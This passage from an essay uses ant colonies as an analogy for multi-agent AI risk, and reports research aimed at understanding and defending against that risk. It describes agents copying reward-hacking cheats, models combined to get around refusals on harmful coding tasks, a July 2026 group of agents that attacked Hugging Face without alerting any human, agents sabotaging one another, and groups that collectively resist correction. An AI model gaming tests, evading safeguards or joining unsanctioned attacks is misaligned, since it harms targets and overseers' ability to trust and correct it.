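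Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested emergence more directly in *Benchmarking LLMs' Swarm intelligence*. In their benchmark, SwarmBench, each agent sees only the 5-by-5 patch of grid around it and can broadcast a short anonymous message to nearby agents. The groups have to hunt prey, synchronize, forage, flock or push an obstacle away from an exit. None of the 13 models was best at every task. Only two scored above zero at pushing an irregular obstacle, the task closest to the ants' load.

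Adding agents did not reliably improve results. Groups of 16 pushed a simpler, square obstacle better than groups of 8, and hunting went best with 12 agents. Foraging got worse as numbers grew, probably because of congestion. Messages strongly influenced what an agent did next, but their content was only weakly related to the group's success, and the agents' movement was a much better predictor. The models dated from 2025, had no training for the tasks and could remember only five observations, so their scores are a poor guide to what newer or specially trained agents can do.

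In *Waggle*, Zou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a single model on local decisions produced by a stronger model, and all the agents run this trained model. No agent has a role or knows how many others there are. Each sees its own evidence and the claims that reach it from its neighbours, along with how well supported and how disputed each claim is and how soon it will expire. In a single decision, the agent chooses an action, a message and whether to revise a claim it has committed to.

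One test, Silo-Bench, splits the information needed for an answer among the agents. The success rates, in percent, were as follows.

| Method | 16 agents | 32 agents | 64 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| No communication | 10.7 | 9.8 | 11.7 |
| Simple messages | 74.7 | 67.0 | 14.3 |
| Hand-written local rule | 77.6 | 69.7 | 15.0 |
| Waggle | 86.3 | 79.0 | 58.2 |

With 16 agents, a hand-written rule did almost as well as Waggle's trained one. With 64, the hand-written rule and simple messaging were barely better than no communication, while Waggle still solved more than half of the problems and 17 percent of the hardest ones. Without retraining, groups of 128 had about 83 percent of the success rate of groups of 64.

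Zou and colleagues also tested for something close to lock-in by giving groups evidence against an answer they had settled on. Waggle's groups recovered in 88.5 percent of cases. Recovery fell sharply when the researchers prevented agents from reversing a commitment. When they stopped old claims from fading, most groups still recovered, but more slowly. Evaporation in ant colony optimization likewise affects how fast a change happens but not its direction.

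Waggle is good evidence that a useful local rule can exist for agents other than ants. But that rule came from central training on examples of good decisions, not from putting capable agents together, and it runs inside fixed software that checks every decision, delivers the messages and deletes expired claims. Evolution similarly shaped ants' behaviour over millions of years of colony life. Agents built by different companies for different customers would have no such shared preparation.

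### Why patchwork AGI is a different argument

Tomašev and colleagues illustrate patchwork AGI with the example of producing a financial report. One agent, the orchestrator, asks a second to find news and company filings. A third extracts the figures, and a fourth runs code to analyse them. The orchestrator then combines the results into a report that none of the agents could have produced alone.

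In the financial example, every skill the group uses already belongs to one of its members, and the group gains by combining them. In an ant colony, the ants that carry a load are nearly interchangeable, and no single ant holds the memory that guides the load. The financial group also has an orchestrator, which makes it a managed team rather than a swarm. Tomašev and colleagues think patchwork AGI might emerge without an orchestrator if agents can find each other and buy the skills they lack, but that would be a market of specialists. Results about simple agents following local rules therefore do little to confirm or refute their hypothesis. For example, SwarmBench's low scores come from a setting that forbids the roles and delegation a patchwork would rely on.

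The argument for expecting a network of AI agents is mainly economic. A frontier model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses choose cheaper models that are good enough, which creates demand for many specialized agents and for systems that route work among them. Shared standards such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent make these agents easier to connect. If connecting agents remains costly, the network will stay sparse and general intelligence will emerge later or not at all. If the cost falls to nearly zero, the network could grow faster than the safeguards around it. A better orchestrator could also produce a sudden jump in capability by using existing agents in new ways.

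Firms are an imperfect precedent for patchwork AGI because their employees are already generally intelligent. A research institute shows that such people can achieve more together than any of them could alone, but not that general intelligence can come from members that lack it. An ant colony does not show this either, because the abilities it has and its members lack are narrow.

Tomašev and colleagues could answer that their definition of AGI requires only breadth, which enough specialists could provide together. Unfamiliar tasks would still be difficult, because something has to work out which skills are needed and notice when a result is wrong. A single orchestrator that could do that in every field would be close to general intelligence itself. The hypothesis is most distinctive if the network can divide up new problems well even though no single agent in it can.

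Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents built from the same base model would coordinate more easily and have fewer conflicting aims. But such agents would also tend to share the same weaknesses, and a patchwork needs members with different skills.

### How patchy single models still are

The case for patchwork AGI also depends on single models having large gaps in ability. Tomašev and colleagues pointed out in December 2025 that the same model could solve PhD-level problems and make embarrassing mistakes on easy ones. They added that most models had a time horizon below three hours on software tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025), a paper from the AI evaluation organization METR, defined a model's time horizon as the time a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

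The three-hour figure soon went out of date. In November 2026, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), with new results that include much longer tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, said that horizons had been doubling every four months and that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. At that rate, a three-hour horizon in December 2025 would have grown to about 20 hours by November 2026. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that plausible errors in the human times could shift METR's horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, although the doubling time hardly changed.

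Models remain uneven in other ways. In two METR tests of judgement that Newsroom America also describes, METR's staff considered none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful, and models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Work inside AI companies also shows this unevenness. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates extrapolated from METR's results with data from OpenAI and Google on their own work. At a success rate of 80 percent, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's real ones and 41 times as long as Google's.

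One of the two gaps has narrowed much more than the other, and it is the one a network could most easily fill. Agents can divide a long task into short ones, but they can supply missing judgement only if some member of the network has it. If every available model is weak at choosing a research direction, passing the choice from one to another will not help much. A human could make the choice, and Tomašev and colleagues allow for people in the network. They count such a network as patchwork AGI in a weaker sense, provided the people do narrow jobs and the agents set the goals.

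Whether a group adds anything also depends on what one agent could do with the same resources. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of Collective AI*, propose a measure for this, the collaboration gain:

Γ = Φ_M / Φ_S

Φ_M is the group's performance, and Φ_S is the best a single agent can achieve with the group's whole budget. If ten agents solve 60 percent of a set of problems and one agent with ten times its usual budget solves 50 percent, Γ is 1.2. If the single agent also reaches 60 percent, Γ is 1, and the group's advantage over a single agent with the usual budget came from extra computation.

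This excludes some of what researchers call swarm intelligence. In *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd*, Brenne and Meske (2026) asked three language models to estimate uncertain quantities and averaged the answers, which lowered the average error by up to 37 percentage points. They call the models a swarm, though the models never interacted. Averaging repeated answers from one model can also reduce error, so Fan and colleagues' method would attribute that part of the improvement to the single agent.

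As single models improve, Φ_S rises, so a group must also improve to keep its advantage. The economic case for patchwork AGI amounts to a prediction that Γ will stay above 1 across a wide range of tasks, because the same money will buy better work from a network of cheap specialists than from one frontier model.

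## What the analogy shows about multi-agent AI risk

A group of agents can pose risks that none of its members poses alone. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) uses termites to illustrate two possible sources of such risks, emergent capabilities and emergent goals. Mound building is an emergent capability because a colony can build a mound but a single termite cannot. It is also an emergent goal, because assuming that the colony aims to build a mound helps predict much of its behavior, while assuming the same of a single termite helps little in predicting its next move. Moderation bots on a social network could similarly develop an emergent goal, together steadily shifting users' political views even if each bot only raises engagement or filters unwanted posts.

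In February 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no examples of collective agency among advanced AI agents, so they drew on examples from insects and simple robots. Insect colonies suggest that testing single members does not reveal how a group will behave, that positive feedback spreads errors, and that a leaderless group withstands the loss of members and is easier to steer by changing its surroundings. By late 2026, experiments with language models and one large incident had tested these ideas.

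### What tests of single agents miss

On a bridge with two equal branches, a single ant has no preference, yet a colony commits to one branch. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) found a similar difference between individual and group behavior in language models and measured how it depends on group size. Their agents play a naming game. At each step, two random agents each choose one of two words. Each gains 100 points if the words match and loses 50 if they don't. Each agent sees its partner's word and remembers its last five encounters, but knows nothing about the rest of the group.

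An encounter has four possible outcomes and an agent remembers at most five encounters, so its memory can be in only 1 + 4 + 4² + 4³ + 4⁴ + 4⁵ = 1,365 states. The researchers extracted the model's choice probabilities for every state and used them to simulate large groups. The results closely matched runs with the actual models.

Researchers tested four models on eleven word pairs known to bring out social biases. Agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4o started out neutral between "White" and "African", but groups settled on "African" in 60 percent of runs with 3 agents, 72 percent with 10, 98 percent with 100 and 100 percent with 1,000. Single agents based on Meta's Llama 3.1 preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay", so someone who tested only one agent or a group of five would have predicted the wrong word for larger groups.

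In the ant experiment, chance determined which of the equal branches the ants settled on. Chance also determines the outcome in small groups of models, where an early lead spreads quickly. In large groups, the random effects average out, and the outcome depends on how the model responds to a mixed history of its own and its partners' choices. Flint and colleagues could calculate the outcome for very large groups from the table of a single agent's 1,365 states. The usual test, with an empty memory, covers only one of those states. Tests of single agents can therefore predict a group's behavior if they cover reactions to other agents and the rules of interaction are known, but few real deployments have rules this simple.

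The experiment shows a gap between individual and group preferences, but it doesn't show harm, because neither word in the game is a wrong answer. Hammond and colleagues cite a more direct case, in which researchers split harmful programming tasks between a capable model that refuses dangerous requests and a weak model that does not. This team was orchestrated, since someone had to divide the tasks. Each model alone succeeded less than 3 percent of the time, but together they succeeded 43 percent of the time.

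*Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues) reports conformity and collusion-like coordination that nobody had asked for, and finds that safeguards on individual agents could not prevent them. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) concludes more generally that groups often lack the safety properties of their members. For example, agents that each accept correction may resist it collectively.

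### How errors spread

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests was faulty, so that every correct solution failed it. Vaid instructed the agents to report faulty tests and not to write code just to pass them. Of the agents working alone, 7 percent cheated this way. Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' submissions, which an automatic check had marked as accepted or rejected. Once the record contained an accepted cheat, 94 percent of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

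Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. On one problem, the share of cheaters among the others grew from 11 percent to 30 percent over three further rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the rest. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so these rates depend heavily on the task.

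Cheating of this kind spreads by stigmergy, with agents responding to a shared record as ants respond to a trail. But agents respond much more strongly to a single example. Under the choice rule for Argentine ants, one crossing on an unmarked bridge raises the next ant's chance of taking the same branch from 0.50 to 0.52. One accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44 to 96 percent in the model that Vaid used most, and from 9 to 86 percent in GPT-4.1. Much of the high starting rate in teams came from one sentence telling agents that code passing the visible tests is accepted. A colony commits to a branch only after many ants choose it, which filters out isolated mistakes, but the agents in these teams had no such filter.

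A pheromone mark also carries much less information than a submission. It shows only that ants have passed, whereas a teammate's cheat demonstrates a working method. The record can also mark the cheat as accepted, and agents copied the same code far more often when it did. But rejecting a cheat leaves its method visible to other agents. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat still cheated.

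Vaid's agents broke a rule in their instructions, whereas ants in an ant mill are still following their usual rule. Whether an agent cheated depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid cautions that the ranking of models may change with the setting, because other researchers found that an earlier Claude model copied such cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

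### How the July 2026 group was organized

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI meant to run separately on security tests began to communicate, and many joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, studied the group afterwards. According to their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files to a shared board within five days, and about 700 took part in the attack. The investigators relied on AI agents for much of their analysis and caught several errors in it, so the finer counts are approximate.

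The group had no appointed leader, and some of its habits spread much as they would in a colony. One agent set up an inbox because the main list of messages had grown too long, and within hours another agent saw such an inbox and copied the idea. Participation in the attack showed positive feedback, rising from about 20 percent of the agents on the board to over 90 percent after one of them reported an early success.

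In other ways, the group was more like a firm. One agent became a coordinator and sent about 10 percent of all assignments while it was active. Recipients often passed on parts of the work, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that traced back to this coordinator. Other agents coordinated the attack itself and divided it into specialized areas of work. Nearly 25,000 messages named a recipient, which a pheromone trail cannot do. The group had no controller, since most assignments did not come from this coordinator, but losing certain members might still have mattered.

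The incident does not settle how much the group depended on its coordinators. The agent that founded the board had less budget left than a newcomer with the same task, so it passed on its notes and the newcomer became the coordinator. The group's work continued after that handover. Early on July 12, however, many runs ended at the same moment, including those of all the attack's identified central coordinators, and activity then fell sharply. The loss of many ordinary members and the attack's failure to produce the information the agents were looking for could also explain the fall, since an ant colony that lost many of its foragers and found no food would slow down too.

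By Hammond and colleagues' standard, the incident is better evidence of an emergent capability than of an emergent goal. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone. But the group's aim was mostly an extension of what its members were already pursuing, whereas a single termite has no comparable aim. Nearly all of the 100 agents sampled from the busiest hour of recruitment were seeking information that could help them pass their own tests.

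### The dispute over the word "swarm"

The agents sometimes called their group a swarm, and commentators adopted the word. In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport objected to it. An agent's record of its earlier steps can grow until it confuses the language model, Newport explained, so the agent hands single steps to new loops that start with a short prompt. Newport concluded that "swarm" was a dramatic name for "a prompt management strategy".

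On September 1, 2026, Newport added a correction saying that the description fits ordinary coding agents, but that in July OpenAI had been running many hundreds of independent loops, which rarely or never delegated to loops of their own. The original objection therefore applies to orchestrated teams, which are not swarms in the biological sense either. The July group is harder to classify because it formed without a controller but soon had coordinators, a board that every member could read, and members that made plans.

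*When Models Identify as a Swarm* proposes that the word "swarm" may have affected the agents. Language models can take on different identities in different contexts, and these identities affect how they act. An agent that describes itself as part of a swarm might defer to other agents about which tasks to do, imitate them and put the group first. Its messages would then encourage other agents to describe themselves the same way, which would be another case of positive feedback.

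The evidence for this is a few fragments of written reasoning and messages. Other fragments use words such as "peers" and "collective". A reader of the essay suggested reciprocity instead, meaning that agents help others because they expect help in return. Reciprocity does not easily explain why some agents ended their own runs to gather information for the rest, since they could not be repaid. But many of them had concluded that their own task was already lost, so they gave up little.

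Training offers a simpler explanation. Anderson reports that OpenAI attributes much of the agents' deference to their training as subagents, which carry out work for an orchestrator. If that is right, the agents carried a habit learned in managed teams into a group without a manager. Comparing agents that used collective language with agents that did not, at the same stage and with similar tasks, would help distinguish these explanations.

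### Steering through the shared environment

No ant can give an order to the whole colony, but an experimenter can redirect thousands of ants by closing a path. Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, tested how far this applies to language models. They gave four agents short arithmetic tasks and a shared data store, which each agent's prompt presented as its own workspace. Two of the agents each held half of one calculation, and no prompt mentioned other agents.

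In two independently built versions of the experiment, both agents found the joint answer in 49 and 47 of 50 runs. They never did when each agent had a private store. One sentence in the instructions had almost as large an effect. Agents based on GPT-6 Astra read one another's entries in all 50 runs when told to "check your workspace again before submitting", but in only 1 of 50 without that sentence. Every agent looked at the store at the start, when it was still empty, so only a second look could reveal what a partner had written.

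Deleting messages removes the traces in a shared medium, but making the store private removes the shared medium itself. On July 6, OpenAI erased a message board while replacing the system that held it, and by July 8 newly launched agents had started another. Anderson adds that any process that removes groups will tend to leave the most persistent and covert ones. That is speculative, but it is a reason not to rely only on repeatedly deleting messages.

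Evaporation is subtler than either measure because it lets old traces fade while the medium stays in use. *Axiomatic shared-medium coordination for stigmergic systems* (2026) represents this fading with an operator D that acts on the medium between the agents' steps. In digital media, D often changes nothing, because a record stays as it is until someone alters it. For example, a later wave of agents found the July board after July 13 and adopted the first group's convention for signing messages.

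Designers can build fading in. *Ledger-State Stigmergy* (2026), a paper on agents that coordinate through blockchains, suggests expiry dates for tasks or rewards that shrink with time, so that outdated tasks do not attract agents indefinitely. There is still little evidence that this improves results. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Systems via Pressure Fields and Temporal Decay* (2026), a leaderless system of language models solved 96.7 percent of problems with fading and 86.7 percent without. With 30 trials, that difference could be due to chance.

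Since fading alone does not change which route is ahead in ant colony optimization, new deposits matter too. Vaid's experiments included counterparts of both.

| Measure | Closest ant counterpart | Cheating without it | Cheating with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | Weakening one mark | 96% | 68% |
| New agent with only written notes takes the next problem | Forgetting | 70% | 39% |
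| One warning from an honest agent, cheat unlabelled | Marking another route | 76% | 15% |
| Two warnings, cheat unlabelled | Marking another route more strongly | 76% | 3% |

Replacing the agent removed most of the carried-over habit of cheating, judged against a baseline of 32 percent of agents that cheated on the next problem without ever having seen a cheat. Such habits lie in the text an LLM agent carries from step to step, so they largely disappear when a new agent starts without that text. Warnings worked even better, but only when the record did not mark the cheat as accepted. When it did, 82 percent of agents cheated despite a warning. Vaid therefore recommends marking work as accepted only after it has passed hidden tests.

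MAX–MIN Ant System keeps neglected routes open by setting a minimum pheromone level. A designer could similarly have some AI agents work without access to the shared record. In Vaid's large teams, only 2 of 314 agents with an empty record cheated, so agents without access could independently check a choice that has become popular.

All of these measures require someone who controls the environment. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes settings by who has that control. A company that runs every agent can change the whole system, companies that share a platform have to agree on rules, and the open internet has no central authority. Steering agents by changing their environment is therefore easiest inside a single company and hardest where agents from many owners interact.

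### Kinship, language and shared weights

In most ant species, workers rarely or never reproduce. They pass on their genes through relatives, mainly the queen's offspring, and colonies whose workers cooperate badly produce fewer new colonies. Over many generations, this selection has shaped workers to follow rules that serve the colony. AI agents have no such history. Developers train them on tasks and sometimes on teamwork, but the agents may later form entirely new groups, and the agents in a group may belong to competitors.

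Ant colonies are a poor guide to conflict between AI agents because their foragers all bring food to one nest. Conflict is one of the three main failures in the classification by Hammond and colleagues, alongside miscoordination and collusion. Anderson describes an experiment with a result that the ant model would not predict. Anthropic placed agents in the same codebase and told them to convert it to different programming languages, and the agents tried to shut one another down and went as far as sabotage.

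Language and planning make groups of AI agents faster and easier to interrupt than ant colonies. One message can announce a discovery, explain how to use it and assign the next steps, while ants have to build up a trail by crossing it repeatedly. But an agent can also object to a plan. During the July incident, one agent asked the others for consent before emailing an outside researcher. Another refused on ethical grounds, and the first dropped the plan. Such restraint was rare, and the investigators found no agent that tried to alert a human.

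Ants in a colony are related but not identical, and they spread across tasks because some respond to a given need more readily than others. Copies of one model have the same weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. Suppose each of ten agents has a 10 percent chance of missing a fault. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion. If they all fail on the same inputs, the chance is still 10 percent. About 95 percent of the agents in the July attack were copies of a single research model.

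Shared weights may also help agents work together, as Tomašev and colleagues expected. Abrahamsson and colleagues cite experiments in which leading models coordinated well with copies of themselves but poorly with other models. Even for a team of copies, Anderson recommends that at least the monitor be a different model, ideally from a different family.
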